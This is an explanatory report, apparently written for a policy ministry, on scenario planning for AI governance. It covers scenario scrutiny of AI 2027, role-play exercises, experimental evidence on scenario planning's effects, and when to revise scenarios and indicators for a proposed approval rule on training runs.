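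Writing out a story can also reveal that it depends on an actor ignoring its own interests, for example if countries sign a treaty and none looks for a way out. The AI Futures Project found an inconsistency in its own plan. Its draft had the US and China agree to a pause before anyone had the technology to check compliance, so the writers added a crash programme for verification earlier in the story.

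The last fault is that a policy misses the main problem. In *AI 2027*, a law that makes developers pay for damage would hardly affect the decision on whether to slow down when a Chinese rival is two months behind. But this conclusion depends on the scenario. Someone who mainly fears criminals could write a plausible story in which the courts still function and the same law makes developers more careful. The AI Futures Project accepts this and says the discussion can then turn to which story is more plausible.

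Passing the test is not enough reason to recommend a plan. Scenario scrutiny also has drawbacks. Readers may argue about minor details, and busy officials may not have time for a long story. Writers may grow too confident about parts they skipped over, or design a policy that works only in the future they described.

In comments on the AI Futures Project's post, one reader objected that leaders such as Trump do not reliably follow their countries' interests. The reply was that a plan may rely on such behaviour if its supporters explain why they expect it. Another reader wanted each scenario to specify who has the authority to pause, verify and enforce. Verification is a serious problem for the approval rule in Too Close to Stop, because neither country's authority can inspect training runs in the other.

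The verification programme shows that writing a story can make a plan more consistent, but it doesn't show that governments will adopt the plan. The work led to *AI 2040: Plan A*, and Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

### Role-play

In a role-play, other people decide how each actor responds, which a writer working alone would have to guess. For the approval rule, participants could play a developer, a senator, a Chinese minister and an EU official, each with private goals. In each round they would decide what to do over the next three months. A facilitator could introduce a disaster halfway through and see whether the developer still accepts voluntary inspection.

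*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares this approach with other ways of imagining the future of AI. Novels and films have to entertain, and they tend to give AI a body because robots are easier to show than algorithms. Experts often see the subject from within one discipline, and surveys record what people believe but not why. Avin considers workshops and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools, provided they are realistic, combine several disciplines and use data. This conclusion led directly to Intelligence Rising, a role-play about possible AI futures.

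Role-plays have so far been most useful for finding reactions and conflicts that a writer might miss, such as the use of lie detectors in the exercises for *AI 2027*. In an energy project that Wright and colleagues describe, participants spent three hours playing the winners and losers in a scenario. The organisers studied the relationships between characters to anticipate alliances and conflicts.

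These results are not probabilities, because the players do not risk their own careers or countries and the facilitator's choice of goals and crises affects how the games end. If six of ten games end with an approval rule, the ministry should not conclude that the rule has a 60% chance of being adopted.

### Does scenario work improve decisions?

Advocates of scenario planning can point to successes, such as a credit union that survived the 2001 collapse of Enron, its only corporate sponsor, because its managers had considered scenarios without Enron and reduced their dependence on it. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016) retell this case in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, but say there is almost no systematic evidence of the method's effects on executives' judgement. Companies that wrote scenarios and failed anyway have less reason to publicise them. Frith and Tapinos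 (2020) also find that most writers on scenario planning assert that it is effective but rarely show how particular steps lead to particular results.

The early experiments, all on students, gave conflicting results about whether scenarios make people more or less confident in their forecasts. In experiments Schoemaker reported in 1993, MBA students became less confident after using scenarios, widening the ranges around their forecasts of quantities such as market share. Schoemaker attributed this to scenarios using one bias, the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, overconfidence. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found that scenarios made psychology undergraduates more confident than a control group about forecasts five decades ahead. Schoemaker had no control group, and the MBA students knew more about their subject, so either difference might explain the conflict.

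In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues tested professionals who were making real recommendations about American freight infrastructure. Each expert answered a questionnaire before seeing any scenario, spent the morning of a workshop on one randomly assigned scenario, and then discussed the results from all the scenarios. The table compares the experts' answers before the workshop with their answers after considering every scenario.

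| Workshop | Pairs of answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State Department of Transportation | 343, on 16 investments | 55% changed, and the number with the highest confidence went from 158 to 157 |
| An ocean port | 285, on 15 investments | 69% changed, and average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814 |
| US Department of Transportation | 351, from 27 experts on 13 types of infrastructure | Support for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% |

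The totals stayed stable even though confidence changed in many individual cases. In Washington State, it fell from the highest level in 51 cases and rose to it in 50. Scenarios therefore changed people's minds without making them more cautious overall.

The content of a scenario also affected the answers. At the port, when an expert's group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. Officials whose ministry shows them only one scenario may therefore come to favour policies that suit it, even if it is unlikely. The effect may look stronger than it was, because the same experts had just voted on which investments were useful.

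Phadnis and colleagues could not use a control group because the agencies needed every expert's advice, so they could not rule out that a day's discussion alone might have changed many of the answers. The 351 answers on flexibility came from only 27 people, so they provide less evidence than 351 independent answers would. Nobody checked whether the more flexible strategies turned out better. Flexibility is probably worth more in AI than in road building, because the technology changes faster, but it can also become an excuse for delay.

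Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, found that participants in four companies moved toward more intuitive decisions, which is an improvement only if their intuition is good. Wright and colleagues report on a British project about work in 2030 that government and colleges used widely but employers used less. They also describe an attempt to revive Tasmania's economy that achieved less than its organisers had hoped. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 evaluations of scenario planning and still called for more research on a broader base of evidence.

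*The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2022) argues that the need for evidence was pressing before the coronavirus pandemic and has grown since. A ministry could help provide that evidence by giving its scenarios to a randomly chosen half of its policy teams. Outside reviewers who do not know which teams had the scenarios could then compare how many serious risks each plan missed.

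### When to revise the scenarios

The RAND report warns that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society before the end of the decade. But developers release new models every few weeks, and officials would soon stop using scenarios that changed with every release. The ministry can update its indicators every month and ask the panel for new probabilities every quarter or after a trigger. It needs to rewrite the stories only when one of their assumptions fails.

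For the approval rule, several events would force a revision:

- One of the four jurisdictions adopts the rule. The ministry then needs a new focal event, such as the authority's first refusal of a training run.
- A disaster happens. This leaves only Brakes and Too Close to Stop, which the ministry should divide further, perhaps by whether the two countries can verify each other's training runs.
- Trump withdraws the executive order or leaves office early, which changes an assumption behind all four scenarios.
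- Developers move their largest training runs to a country outside the four jurisdictions. A rule could then pass and have little effect.

Updating the odds only compares the scenarios with one another, so it can't show that the whole set is out of date. Suppose an event had a probability of 2% in Brakes and 1% in the other three scenarios. If it happens, the odds of Brakes double, even though every scenario made the event very unlikely. The analyst should therefore also record how surprising each observation was in the scenario that fitted it best. One surprise is not enough to discard the set, since about two of every 40 events with a 5% chance should happen anyway. If surprises are much more frequent than that, or several point in the same direction, the ministry needs new scenarios.

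Indicators can become outdated before the scenarios do, and a ministry still waiting for progress on them can miss that it has already happened. The RAND report, published in 2026, lists ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, and FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, as tests on which AI remained well below expert level. Yet another chapter of the same report says that one model scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in February. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

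The approval-rule set also has an expiry date. By the end of 2027, the ministry should know whether there has been a disaster and whether there is a near tie, so only one of the four scenarios will remain. The rule's deadline will still be a year away, and the ministry will need new uncertainties for that year, such as whether an authority can hire its inspectors in time. It should keep the old scenarios and their original probabilities so that someone can check the panel's judgment.
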